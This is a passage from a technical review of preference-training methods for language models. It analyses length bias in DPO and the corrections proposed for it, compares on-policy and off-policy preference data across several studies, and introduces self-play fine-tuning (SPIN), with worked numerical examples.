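One cause of length bias is a systematic difference in length between chosen and rejected responses. Cutting off the good dinner list or deleting a dish from it always makes the rejected response shorter, so a rule that picks the longer response labels every such pair correctly. Using two generators can produce the same pattern without any editing if the stronger one tends to write longer responses. If a developer instead makes rejected responses by padding good answers, training favours shorter responses.

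Another cause is a judge that favours long answers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states that human annotators and reward models prefer longer responses even at equal quality. Park and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of models with 13 billion parameters, in which win rates correlated at 0.96 with the number of different tokens in the answers. The longer answers may also have been better, so the correlation alone doesn't prove bias. But a judge that picks the longer of two equally good answers will make chosen responses longer than rejected ones, even if the lengths were balanced before judging.

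The remaining cause is the loss itself. The DPO margin is a sum over tokens:

$$m = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T_w} \Delta_{w,t} \;-\; \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T_l} \Delta_{l,t}$$

Here $T_w$ and $T_l$ are the numbers of tokens in the chosen and rejected responses, and $\Delta$ is the change in a token's log probability relative to the reference model. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training has raised the log probability of every chosen token by 0.02 nats (units of the natural logarithm) and lowered that of every rejected token by 0.02. If both responses have 100 tokens, the margin is $0.1 \times (2 + 2) = 0.4$. If the chosen response has 400 tokens and the rejected one 100, the margin is $0.1 \times (8 + 2) = 1.0$, although the model distinguishes good tokens from bad ones no better than in the first case.

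The sum amplifies differences in length, but the data and the direction of training determine which length benefits. In the same example, a 100-token chosen response and a 400-token rejected one also have a margin of 1.0. Which response is longer matters when both become more likely or both become less likely. Suppose training raises the log-probability of each chosen token by 0.02 and of each rejected token by 0.01. The margin is then 0.7 if the chosen response is the long one, but −0.2 if the rejected response is, even though each chosen token gained twice as much. If both responses become less likely, as often happens in DPO, the margin is instead larger when the chosen response is the short one.

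A model can also increase the margin without improving its content, because log probabilities are summed over tokens. Suppose it has a 1% chance of stopping after each token, so that its answers average 100 tokens. Halving that chance doubles the average length and raises the log probability of every token that continues the answer by about 0.005. Both responses lose the same amount when they stop. A 400-token chosen response therefore gains about 1.5 nats relative to a 100-token rejected one, which adds 0.15 to the margin.

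### Charging for length

Park and colleagues subtracted a charge of $\alpha$ per token from the reward that the model is supposed to maximise. Repeating the derivation of DPO with this charge gives length-regularized DPO, often called R-DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(m + \alpha\,T_w - \alpha\,T_l\big)\Big]$$

The $\alpha\,T_w$ term discourages length, although the plus sign in front of it may look like a bonus for length. A longer chosen response makes the argument of the logistic function larger from the start, so the model learns less from the pair. At $\alpha = 0.01$, a pair whose chosen response is 300 tokens longer than the rejected one starts with a weight of about 0.05 instead of 0.5. If the chosen response is 300 tokens shorter, the starting weight is about 0.95.

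The length penalty shortened answers considerably and changed win rates, as judged by GPT-4, only slightly at a given $\beta$. Its advantage was clearer when Park and colleagues compared models whose answers were equally long. Ordinary DPO produced answers as short as the regularized models' only with a large $\beta$, which kept the model close to its starting point. The regularized models beat ordinary DPO in this comparison by close to 20% on Anthropic-HH and 15% on TL;DR.

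Based on training curves from Anthropic-HH, Park and colleagues suggest that ordinary DPO quickly exploited the judge's preference for longer answers and failed to learn subtler qualities. Its win rate peaked within the first tenth of an epoch (one pass through the data), when its answers were already almost twice as long as before training, and the answers kept getting longer after that. The regularized model's win rate rose throughout two epochs and ended higher, with answers almost half as long as ordinary DPO's.

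They argue that a small difference in the data produces such long answers through extrapolation, with the bias appearing mainly outside the training distribution. On the dataset's own responses, the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length. On answers that the trained models wrote, which were often longer than anything in the dataset, length explained 30 to 46% of the variation in implicit reward.

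Some correlation would appear even without a preference for length, which weakens that evidence. When a model samples its own answer, each token is on average more likely under that model than under the reference model. These differences add up across tokens, so longer samples tend to have higher implicit rewards. The measurement therefore shows that reward and length are correlated in the model's own answers, but not that extrapolation caused the lengthening.

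### Counting the same number of tokens

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, changed the sum instead. Their method, SamPO, takes an equal number of tokens from each response:

$$m_{\text{SamPO}} = \beta \sum_{t \in S_w} \Delta_{w,t} - \beta \sum_{t \in S_l} \Delta_{l,t}, \qquad |S_w| = |S_l| = \min(T_w, T_l)$$

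$S_w$ and $S_l$ are sets of randomly selected token positions. For a 400-token chosen response and a 100-token rejected one, SamPO uses 100 randomly selected tokens from the chosen response and all 100 from the rejected one. In the earlier example, this lowers the margin from 1.0 back to 0.4.

To test whether length alone affects training, Lu and colleagues took two subsets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. In one, the chosen response was always longer than the rejected one, and in the other it was always shorter. They trained Tulu2-13B-SFT on each subset and on the full dataset. The table shows the average score on five benchmarks. Before preference training, the model averaged 49.69.

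| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response longer | 50.99 | 50.75 |
| Chosen response shorter | 40.59 | 49.73 |
| Full dataset | 51.97 | 52.81 |

DPO on the pairs with shorter chosen responses badly damaged the model, lowering its instruction-following score on IFEval from 37.17 to 6.00. SamPO prevented most of this damage, but the model's average score was practically the same as before training. Lu and colleagues attribute the collapse under DPO to underestimated rewards. The summed loss also pushes down many more rejected tokens in these pairs, so squeezing could also explain the collapse, and benchmark scores can't distinguish the two explanations.

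SamPO removed only part of the length that DPO added. On AlpacaEval 2, Tulu2's answers averaged 262 tokens before preference training, 372 after DPO and 339 after SamPO. Length-regularized DPO reduced the average to 250, but SamPO had a higher length-adjusted win rate (17.6% versus 13.4%). DPO barely changed the length of Llama3-8B-Instruct's answers, which averaged 421 tokens before and 422 after. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model's extensive earlier training had stabilized the length of its answers.

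They also tried averaging the changes over each response's tokens and multiplying the difference by the mean length of the pair. This scored lower than SamPO on both the benchmarks and AlpacaEval 2. In the worked example, it would give a margin of $0.1 \times 250 \times 0.04 = 1.0$, the same as in ordinary DPO, because the multiplier reintroduces the length of the pair.

### Averaging over tokens

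Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, averaged without such a multiplier and also removed the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{T_w}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{T_l}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

The reward is now the average log probability per token, scaled by $\beta$, and $\gamma$ is the target margin by which the chosen response's reward should exceed the rejected response's. Because an average is much smaller than a sum, $\beta$ has to be larger, and Meng and colleagues recommend 2.0 to 2.5. With $\beta = 2.5$, the changes in the worked example add $2.5 \times 0.04 = 0.1$ to the difference in rewards, regardless of the lengths of the two responses.

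SimPO depended on length normalization. Without it, the length-controlled win rate of Mistral-7B on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, below DPO's 15.1%, and the model produced long, repetitive text. On held-out responses, the correlation between length and average log probability was 0.82 without normalization, 0.59 under DPO and 0.34 under SimPO. However, a higher correlation does not reliably mean longer answers, since Meng and colleagues found that DPO's answers were about as long as SimPO's, or slightly shorter.

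In tests by Lu and colleagues, SimPO sometimes overcorrected for length bias. Pythia-2.8B trained with SimPO on Anthropic-HH wrote answers averaging 15 tokens, compared with 250 for DPO. In one example, the human-preferred response was "I'll give you the links", but the model wrote only "Sure!". GPT-4 still preferred the SimPO model's answers to those of the starting model 79% of the time, so a judge may also accept answers that are too short. On TL;DR, SimPO's very short summaries won only 33% of comparisons. SimPO is sensitive to its settings, so better tuning might have prevented some of this.

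Dividing by length also makes the push on each token proportional to $1/T$. Each token of a 100-token rejected response therefore receives four times the push on a token of a 400-token chosen one, and a long, rambling rejected response receives only a weak push per token. The averaged reward also still depends on length. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) found that tokens near the end of a response have higher log probabilities than earlier ones, so longer responses have higher averages. SimPO has no reference model to cancel this trend.

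### When the correction goes too far

The developers of Ling, a family of language models from 2025, tried length-regularized DPO in early experiments. It shortened the outputs as intended but performed worse overall than ordinary DPO, particularly on mathematics and programming. They suspect that difficult problems need long solutions, which the regularization suppresses. The formula supports this explanation, because it penalizes every token by the same $\alpha$, whether the token belongs to an empty pleasantry or a necessary step in a proof. A single value of $\alpha$ can therefore be too low for conversation and too high for mathematics.

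Reward models can also overcorrect. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on GSM8K problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote a correct and an incorrect solution to each problem, averaging about 171 and 184 words respectively. It then expanded the correct solution to about 477 words without changing the answer. The table shows how often each reward model ranked the correct solution above the incorrect one. The last column gives the results after a repair described below.

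| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution | Verbose, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, could not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of similar length. It appeared accurate only when the correct solution was much longer. The other four had the opposite bias, toward shorter solutions. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity, yet AllenAI-Llama-8B scored a concise wrong solution above a verbose correct one in almost 44% of cases. A penalty for padding is reasonable, but it should not be large enough to rank a wrong answer above a correct one.

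The repair changes the reward model's internal activations. Fein and colleagues averaged the activations for verbose solutions and for concise ones, and took the difference between the averages as the direction that represents verbosity. With $p$ as this direction scaled to length one, and $h$ as the activation for a new response, they replaced $h$ with

$$h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

which removes the part of the activation that lies along $p$. The same procedure reduced DeBERTa's preference for long solutions and the newer models' preference for short ones. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the reward models picked the best of 64 candidate solutions to GSM8K problems, the accuracy of their picks rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

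A developer could also try to estimate the judges' length bias from the preference labels instead of choosing a length penalty by hand. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) adds a learned number $\theta$ to the margin if the chosen response has at least 1.5 times as many words as the rejected one, and subtracts it if the rejected response is longer by at least that factor. On MultiPref, a dataset with 227 human annotators, this removed about half of the lengthening that DPO caused, with no loss in judged quality.

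Ferrara and colleagues also prove a limit on any method that uses only the labels. If every annotator favours long answers equally, their choices look exactly the same as if long answers were better. Differences between annotators show who favours length more, but not how much of the shared preference is bias. Someone has to use information from outside the dataset to decide how long the answers should be.

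### Which repair addresses which cause

| Repair | Unequal lengths in the data | Judge that favours length | Loss that sums over tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching lengths within each pair | Removes the difference | Stops length from deciding the label | Gives both sums equally many terms |
| Length-regularized DPO | Offsets it with a fixed charge | Offsets it with a fixed charge | Leaves the sum in place |
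| Bias-adjusted DPO | Offsets it with a learned term | Offsets it with a learned term | Leaves the sum in place |
| SamPO | No | No | Uses equally many tokens |
| SimPO | No | No | Uses averages |
| Removing the verbosity direction | Only in pairs the reward model labels | Yes, for that reward model | No |
| Length-controlled evaluation | No | Only when scoring the finished model | No |

Matching lengths within each pair addresses all three causes during training. When corrupting text, the developer can replace a dish instead of deleting it. For sampled text, the developer can generate several candidates and pair those of similar length, or limit the permitted difference as the Olmo 3 team did. Lengths, like other surface features, have to match for each kind of prompt, not just on average. The main drawback is that pairs of equally long responses can't teach the model when a short answer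 is better than a long one. Discarding every unequal pair could also remove many of the problems that need long solutions.

SamPO and SimPO can't remove a length difference that is already in the data. In the earlier example, halving the model's chance of stopping was enough to widen the margin by 0.15. Under SamPO, the same change would still add about 0.05 on average, because the lower probability at the stopping point counts for less in the longer response. A developer whose rejected responses are all truncated copies should change the data first.

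Length-controlled evaluation addresses a different problem. A judge that favors long answers can make a verbose model look better than it is. AlpacaEval 2 reports a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. This adjustment can change which training method scores higher. Meng and colleagues found that Mistral-7B-Instruct won 28.8% of comparisons after CPO and 24.9% after DPO. With length controlled, CPO's score fell to 23.8% and DPO's rose to 26.8%.

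Adjusting win rates for length doesn't show whether a model's answers have become too short. Claude 3 Opus, which wrote the shortest answers among the leading models that Meng and colleagues list, rises from 29.1% to 40.5% after the adjustment. The increase is fair if its answers are concise and complete, but a model that leaves out necessary steps could benefit in the same way. Developers who penalise length therefore also need tests with checkable answers, such as the mathematics and programming problems on which the Ling models did worse.

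## Controlled comparisons of on-policy and off-policy data

A preference pair contains two responses, so "on-policy data" can mean several things. The dinner request illustrates the four possible designs.

| Source of the chosen response | Source of the rejected response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | Current model | Two of the model's own dinner lists, ranked by a reward model |
| Elsewhere | Current model | A cookbook editor's list over the model's own |
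| Current model | Elsewhere | The model's own list over a smaller model's |
| Elsewhere | Elsewhere | Two lists from a public dataset |

Most comparisons are between pairs written entirely by the current model and pairs from a fixed dataset, so they change the source of both the chosen and rejected responses. Often they also change the labeller, because a reward model has to rank the new samples. To isolate the effect of on-policy negatives, researchers would have to change only the rejected responses and keep the chosen responses, the labeller and the number of updates the same.

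On-policy negatives are not enough by themselves, since models trained with their own answers always as the rejected responses did badly in the safety experiments of *More is Less*.

### Fresh samples and the push on negatives

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) separated on-policy sampling from the negative gradient, the part of an update that makes some responses less likely. Reinforcement learning combines the two. DPO on a fixed dataset has only the negative gradient, while a method that keeps sampling answers and imitates the best ones has only the on-policy sampling.

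They ran their tests at three levels of realism:

- In a bandit problem, the model gives one response and receives one known reward. Each response was a sequence of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100. One reward function peaked where the reference model seldom went, and another peaked close to its usual output.
- In the length tasks, a language model earned its reward for the length of its response. In one version shorter was always better, which pulled the model far from its habits. In another, the best length was the average length in the dataset.
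- In the full-scale tests, Pythia-1.4B trained on AlpacaFarm and a Mistral 7B model on UltraFeedback.

Tajwar and colleagues varied how fresh the samples were by changing how many responses the model generated at a time, while always using 64 per update. With batches of 64, every update uses new samples, whereas with batches of 256, the fourth update uses samples from a model three updates old. Under PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, smaller batches shortened responses faster when short responses earned the highest reward, but made almost no difference when average-length responses did. On AlpacaFarm, fresher samples also gave higher rewards with two other methods. One of these, reward-weighted regression, only raises probabilities, so fresh samples can help even when training uses no rejected responses.

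Reusing samples did not always hurt performance. PPO did about as well with eight updates per sample as with one, which Tajwar and colleagues attribute to its built-in filter for samples that have become too off-policy. A method that imitates the best of several samples improved with two updates per sample but got worse with many more.

They tested the negative gradient on fixed datasets by comparing DPO with imitation of the preferred responses alone. DPO did much better when shorter responses were better, about equally well when responses of average length were best, and better on both full-scale datasets. In the bandit problem, they took an imitation method and added a term that lowers the probability of the worse responses. This closed the method's gap to IPO. Since the data stayed the same, the added term must have helped.

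Combining the two ingredients also worked well. On the length tasks, DPO on the current model's own samples, ranked by a reward model, beat both offline DPO and PPO when the target was far from the lengths the model usually produced. However, the comparison with offline DPO changed the labeller as well as the responses, because the offline pairs came already labelled.

### Mode-seeking

Tajwar and colleagues explain these results by the route that training takes to its target. Let $q$ be the ideal distribution over responses and $p$ the model's current one. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the same measure that penalises distance from the reference model, can run in either direction. Imitating good responses minimises the forward divergence, $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[q \,\|\, p]$, and on-policy reinforcement learning minimises the reverse, $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[p \,\|\, q]$. Both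 reach zero only when $p = q$. If the model could adjust the logit of each response separately, one step of size $\eta$ would change the log probability of response $y$ by

$$\text{forward: } \eta\,\big[q(y) - p(y)\big] \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } \eta\, p(y)\left[\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} + \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[p \,\|\, q]\right]$$

plus a constant that keeps the total probability at one.

Suppose a curry list and a taco list are equally good, but the model mostly writes a list with chicken. The table shows one step with $\eta = 1$.

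| Response | Target | Now | After a forward step | After a reverse step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curry list | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Taco list | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Chicken list | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.37 |

The reverse step is mode-seeking. It takes more probability from the chicken list and gives most of it to the curry list, the good answer that was already more likely. The forward step is mode-covering, since it raises the low-probability taco list by a larger factor than the curry list. When good answers are already likely, neither step needs to change the model much, which fits the small differences in the average-length task.

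DPO on fixed data doesn't minimise the reverse divergence. For such methods, Tajwar and colleagues' argument rests, in effect, on the squeezing effect, which helps if the model's most likely output is good and does harm if it isn't. Their formal result is also limited. It shows that for any model there is some dataset on which pushing down rejected responses widens the gap between chosen and rejected responses at least as fast as imitation does, but it doesn't guarantee this for a particular dataset.

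### Coverage, quality and timing

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, looked for the cause of the gap by ruling out explanations. They trained 770-million-parameter language models online and offline with the same IPO loss. In the online runs, the current model wrote both responses for every update, while the offline runs used a fixed dataset. An 11-billion-parameter preference model, used in place of human judgment, labelled the fixed dataset and scored the finished models. A smaller preference model, trained on that labelled dataset, ranked the online samples, so the online runs had the less reliable labeller.

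Online training still generally gave better answers at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and its best results were higher on all four tasks. The researchers tuned the settings of the offline runs but not of the online ones, so poor offline tuning doesn't explain the gap.

Online training may do better because it covers many more kinds of response. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run and trained a new model on them in random order. Using the original order would have reproduced the online run exactly, but the randomly ordered pairs gave little improvement over ordinary offline training, except on the Chat Arena task, where the new model came close to the online one. A little shuffling did no harm, and results got worse only when the order became much more random, so slightly stale pairs don't seem to hurt training.

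Another possible explanation is the quality of the responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues had the finished online model write both responses to each prompt, and the 11-billion-parameter model labelled them. These responses were much better than those in the original dataset, yet offline training on them improved the starting model only slightly. This conflicts with the theory behind offline methods, which predicts that the trained model will be better than the source of its data. The researchers suspect that the theory fails because it assumes that the source could produce any response.

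The offline models had nevertheless learned to rank responses, as their loss trains them to do. They assigned the higher implicit reward to the preferred response in 60 to 70% of pairs in the fixed dataset. The online models did so in 50% of pairs or slightly fewer, although they wrote better answers. Among the offline models, ranking accuracy was almost unrelated to answer quality.

Likelihood displacement helps to explain how a model can rank responses well but write poor ones. The chosen responses in the fixed dataset became less likely in all runs, with the largest drop in the offline runs. An online update acts on responses that the model currently writes, so a successful update changes the model's output directly. Because the output keeps changing, the online run never trains on any fixed set of pairs for long enough to rank the responses in it well.

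The most useful evidence about rejected responses comes from an experiment in which Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with a loss that trains the model only to imitate the better response in each pair. Online training still beat ordinary offline training on two of three tasks, but the shuffled pairs now worked about as well as the online run. The order of the pairs mattered only when training made rejected responses less likely. I think this suggests that stale negatives cause much of the damage. The evidence is indirect, because changing the loss also affects how far the model moves from its starting point.

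They also built offline datasets from different versions of the model. Pairs with one answer from the starting model and one from the online model after 800 steps worked better than pairs from the versions after 800 and 4,000 steps. Having at least one answer close to the starting model seemed to be essential, while a larger difference between the two versions didn't help by itself. The starting model's answer would usually be rejected in the first dataset, but the 800-step answer would usually be chosen in the first and rejected in the second. Because both the chosen and rejected responses changed, the comparison can't isolate the effect of on-policy negatives.

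Larger models didn't remove the problem. With up to 11 billion parameters, the gap between online and ordinary offline training narrowed only slowly.

### Finding the decisive mistake

Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, took all their negatives from a model's own wrong solutions and varied how much of each solution they rejected. Their main method works as follows:

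1. GPT-4-turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems in the style of GSM8K and MATH, with solutions. A 7-billion-parameter model learns to imitate these solutions.
2. This model attempts each problem many times, and the researchers collect eight attempts with a wrong final answer.
3. From each step of a wrong attempt, the model writes new continuations. The researchers use them to estimate the chance that the best of five reaches the correct answer.
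4. They cut the attempt off after the first step at which this chance is lowest. The part up to and including that step is the rejected response, and a complete correct solution is the chosen one.

If a single continuation succeeds with probability $s$, at least one of five succeeds with probability $1-(1-s)^5$. A step that leaves each continuation a 30% chance of success therefore scores about 83%, while a step that leaves a 2% chance scores about 10%, so the cut tends to fall on a mistake the model seldom recovers from.

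Setlur and colleagues also ran DPO with the whole wrong attempts as negatives, but this did not improve on supervised fine-tuning, even after they tuned $\beta$. Sampling negatives from the model's own output was therefore not enough, and the benefit depended on where the rejected text ended. They explain that a wrong solution contains many correct steps, and that training on whole attempts makes these steps less likely too.

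They prove a related result for pairs that share their first steps and differ only in the next one. The advantage of a step is the chance of success after it minus the chance before it. If the preferred steps are drawn according to their advantages, DPO on these pairs has the same optimum as imitation training that gives more weight to steps with higher advantages. The practical method only approximates this. Its chosen solution is complete and may start differently from the rejected one, so training still pushes down any correct steps before the mistake. Cutting the rejected responses also makes them shorter, which adds a surface difference between the two responses in each pair.

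The "eight-fold" in the paper's title refers to the number of synthetic problems. With the cut negatives, a model reached about the same test accuracy as supervised fine-tuning would reach with eight times as many problems. This is not a saving in computation, because the attempts and continuations take a great deal of sampling. The reduction in errors is also much smaller than eight-fold. In the paper's fits, the error rate under supervised fine-tuning falls with the number of problems $D$ as $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH, so eight times the data would cut errors by about 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH.

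Setlur and colleagues found that training a model to imitate its own correct solutions helped about as much as doubling the number of problems. Even with one solution per problem, training on the model's own solutions beat training on those from GPT-4-turbo and Gemini by more than one percentage point. They attribute this to familiarity, since a model can fit text similar to its own without memorising it. This comparison isolates the effect of the source of the positive examples, but for imitation rather than preference training.

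### When the model's own answers are worse

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, found that on-policy pairs can also do worse than a fixed dataset. They trained three models for two rounds. In each round, both responses in a pair came either from UltraFeedback, which contains answers by many models, or from the model being trained. PairRM, a small preference model, labelled all the pairs. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

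| Round 1, then round 2 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own answers | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| UltraFeedback, UltraFeedback | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| UltraFeedback, own answers | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own answers, UltraFeedback | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own answers, own answers | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

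In the first round, Llama gained three times as much from its own answers as from UltraFeedback. Zephyr gained less than half as much from its own answers as from UltraFeedback, and Phi-2 got worse. Zephyr did best when it trained on UltraFeedback first and then on its own answers.

Sun and colleagues propose that preference training has two stages. In the first, preference injection, the model knows little about the labeller's preferences and benefits from diverse responses. In the second, preference fine-tuning, it benefits from high-quality responses, which it can by then produce itself. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues similarly distinguish between introducing behaviour that a model could hardly reach and improving behaviour that it already shows.

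To separate these properties from authorship, Sun and colleagues trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama, which were better but less diverse than UltraFeedback's. In the first round, Llama's pairs raised Zephyr's length-adjusted score by 5.4 points, compared with 5.6 for Zephyr's own pairs and 12.7 for UltraFeedback. In a second round, after a first on UltraFeedback, the gains were 8.6 points with Llama's pairs, 12.5 with Zephyr's own and 3.0 with more UltraFeedback. The larger gain from Zephyr's own pairs suggests that on-policy pairs have some benefit beyond their quality. Without the length adjustment, however, the win rates were 37.0% after Llama's pairs and 36.9% after Zephyr's own, so the advantage depends on how one corrects for length.

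They also offer a test for deciding which data to use. PairRM compares the model's answers with the dataset's answers to the same prompts, and the developer trains on whichever source wins more often. The printed formula for the score swaps the two sources, but the algorithm and the reported values match this description. The test picked the better source in 14 of 15 cases, covering five models with three starting points each. In some cases the difference between the sources was well under a point, so those cases are weak evidence for the test.

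The test measures whose answers the labeller prefers, not a stage of training, so its success also supports the simpler rule of training on the better answers. That rule is close to Pan and colleagues' emphasis on the chosen response. The test can't show whether a weak model like Phi-2 is harmed by its poor chosen responses or by its on-policy negatives, because the chosen and rejected responses change source together.

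### Adding old answers to new ones

Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*, removed the pairs altogether. Their method, CBPO, gives every response its own target, whoever wrote it:

$$\ell(x,y) = \left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} + \log \hat Z(x)\right]^2$$

Here $r$ is a reward from an automatic check of the answer, and $\hat Z(x)$ is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over 24 answers from the reference model. Suppose $\beta = 1$, correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and the reference model is right half the time. The target probability is then 1.46 times the original for correct answers and 0.54 times for wrong ones. Training stops lowering a wrong answer's probability once it reaches the target, which limits the harm from a negative that is old or comes from another model.

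For each of 16,254 mathematics problems, the training data included two correct solutions and one incorrect one, all generated by the same 32-billion-parameter model. The table shows Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy, averaged over four benchmarks with 32 answers per problem.

| Training | Responses used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Correct solutions by the larger model | 36.8% |
| DPO | Correct and incorrect solutions by the larger model | 37.0% |
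| CBPO, offline | The same, plus reference answers | 38.3% |
| CBPO, on-policy | Current answers | 41.8% |
| CBPO, off-policy | Current, earlier and reference answers | 42.7% |
| CBPO, unified | All of these | 44.6% |

The first two rows use the same model, problems, number of correct solutions and number of updates. DPO's off-policy negatives added only 0.2 points, and 0.3 with Qwen3-8B. One model wrote both the correct and the incorrect solutions, so they couldn't be told apart by author.

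The on-policy runs score several points higher, but this doesn't show that on-policy negatives caused the gain, because those runs also replaced the larger model's correct solutions with the current model's own and kept collecting answers throughout training.

In a separate test, keeping earlier answers raised accuracy by 1.9 points over discarding them. This does not contradict the shuffling experiment, in which stale pairs did badly, because the model there had no fresh samples, while Cheng and colleagues added old answers to new ones and gave each a fixed target.

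### Which claims hold up

The next table shows what each of the main comparisons kept constant.

| Comparison | Rejected responses | Chosen responses | Labeller | Amount of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tajwar and colleagues: small or large batches | Differ in age | Differ in age | Same | Same number of updates |
| Tang and colleagues: online or shuffled order | Same set, different order | Same set, different order | Same | Compared at equal KL divergence |
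| Setlur and colleagues: whole or cut attempts | Same source, different length | Same source | Same check of final answers, plus step estimates for the cut | Same synthetic problems |
| Sun and colleagues: own answers or UltraFeedback | Different source | Different source | Same | Same prompts |
| Cheng and colleagues: DPO or supervised fine-tuning | Added or absent | Same source | Same | Same number of updates |

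None of the comparisons in the table varies only the source of the rejected response. These experiments therefore don't establish the common claim that a model learns more from its own mistakes than from equally bad answers by another model, though the claim may be true. Pan and colleagues' approximation gives a reason to doubt it, because it implies that with fixed chosen responses and small margins, on-policy negatives do little on average except hold the model near its reference.

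The claim about timing has much stronger support. In the shuffling experiment, the model learned less from the same pairs with the same labels when their order didn't match its development, and the batch-size experiments support the same conclusion. Both concern whole pairs rather than rejected responses alone, and the effect shrinks or disappears when the model already commonly produces good answers.

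It also seems that lowering the probability of rejected responses can improve on imitation alone, although the benefit ranged from large in the length tasks to a fraction of a point in CBPO's comparison. On-policy pairs are not always preferable, given Phi-2's losses and the failure of whole wrong solutions in mathematics.

A direct test would train three copies of a model with the same chosen responses, labeller, and number of updates. The rejected responses would come from the current model for the first copy, from its starting version for the second, and from a different model with a similar error rate for the third. Comparing the first two copies would measure the effect of updating the rejected responses as the model trains. Comparing the second and third would measure the effect of using the model's own responses instead of another model's.

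## Regenerating rejected responses from the current model

A model's own samples go stale as training changes the model, so a developer who wants on-policy negatives has to keep sampling. The usual procedure runs in rounds:

1. Sample one or more responses to each prompt from the current model.
2. Build preference pairs. In one version, a fixed good answer is the chosen response and the model's sample is the rejected one. In another, a judge ranks several of the model's samples, and the better and worse ones form the pair.
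3. Freeze a copy of the current model as the reference model and train with DPO or a similar loss.
4. Treat the trained model as the current model and go back to step 1, which also resets the reference model.

Resetting the reference model sets every implicit reward back to zero, so each pair starts the new round with a weight of one half. DPO then measures change from the previous round's model rather than the original model, so small changes can add up over many rounds.

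### Self-play fine-tuning

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced the best-known version with fixed good answers, called SPIN. It needs only prompts and good answers to them, known as demonstrations. They describe it as a game between two versions of one model. The new version learns to tell demonstrations from the old version's responses, and the old version tries to write responses that pass for demonstrations. In round $t+1$, the loss is

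$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPIN}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

where $y$ is the demonstration, $\pi_t$ is the model at the end of the previous round, and $y'$ is a response sampled from $\pi_t$. This is the DPO loss with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. The old model is both the reference model and the source of the rejected responses.

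Training should stop when the model's responses have the same distribution as the demonstrations. Each pair is then as likely to occur with its labels swapped, as in the crossed pairs described earlier, so no change to the model can lower the average loss. Chen and colleagues prove this, and they also prove that if the two distributions differ, some change can lower the loss for at least one value of $\lambda$.

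The proof identifies the stopping point but doesn't show that the rounds reach it. With $p$ as the source of the demonstrations, the best-fit formula derived earlier gives, for a fully optimised round,

$$\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)} \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}\right)^{1-1/\lambda}$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the exponent is zero, and one round is enough. At $\lambda = 5$ it is 0.8, so the model approaches the demonstrations gradually. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the value SPIN used in all but its last round, the exponent is −9, and each round would overshoot further than the last. Suppose again that 20% of the model's dinner lists and 10% of the demonstrations contain a slow dish. A first round trained to the optimum would reduce the model's share to about one in 13,000. Slow dishes would then be far more common in the demonstrations than in the model's lists, so a second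 round trained to the optimum would put one in almost every list. Real rounds end long before the optimum, which is presumably why SPIN works at this setting.

### Results and the hidden mixture

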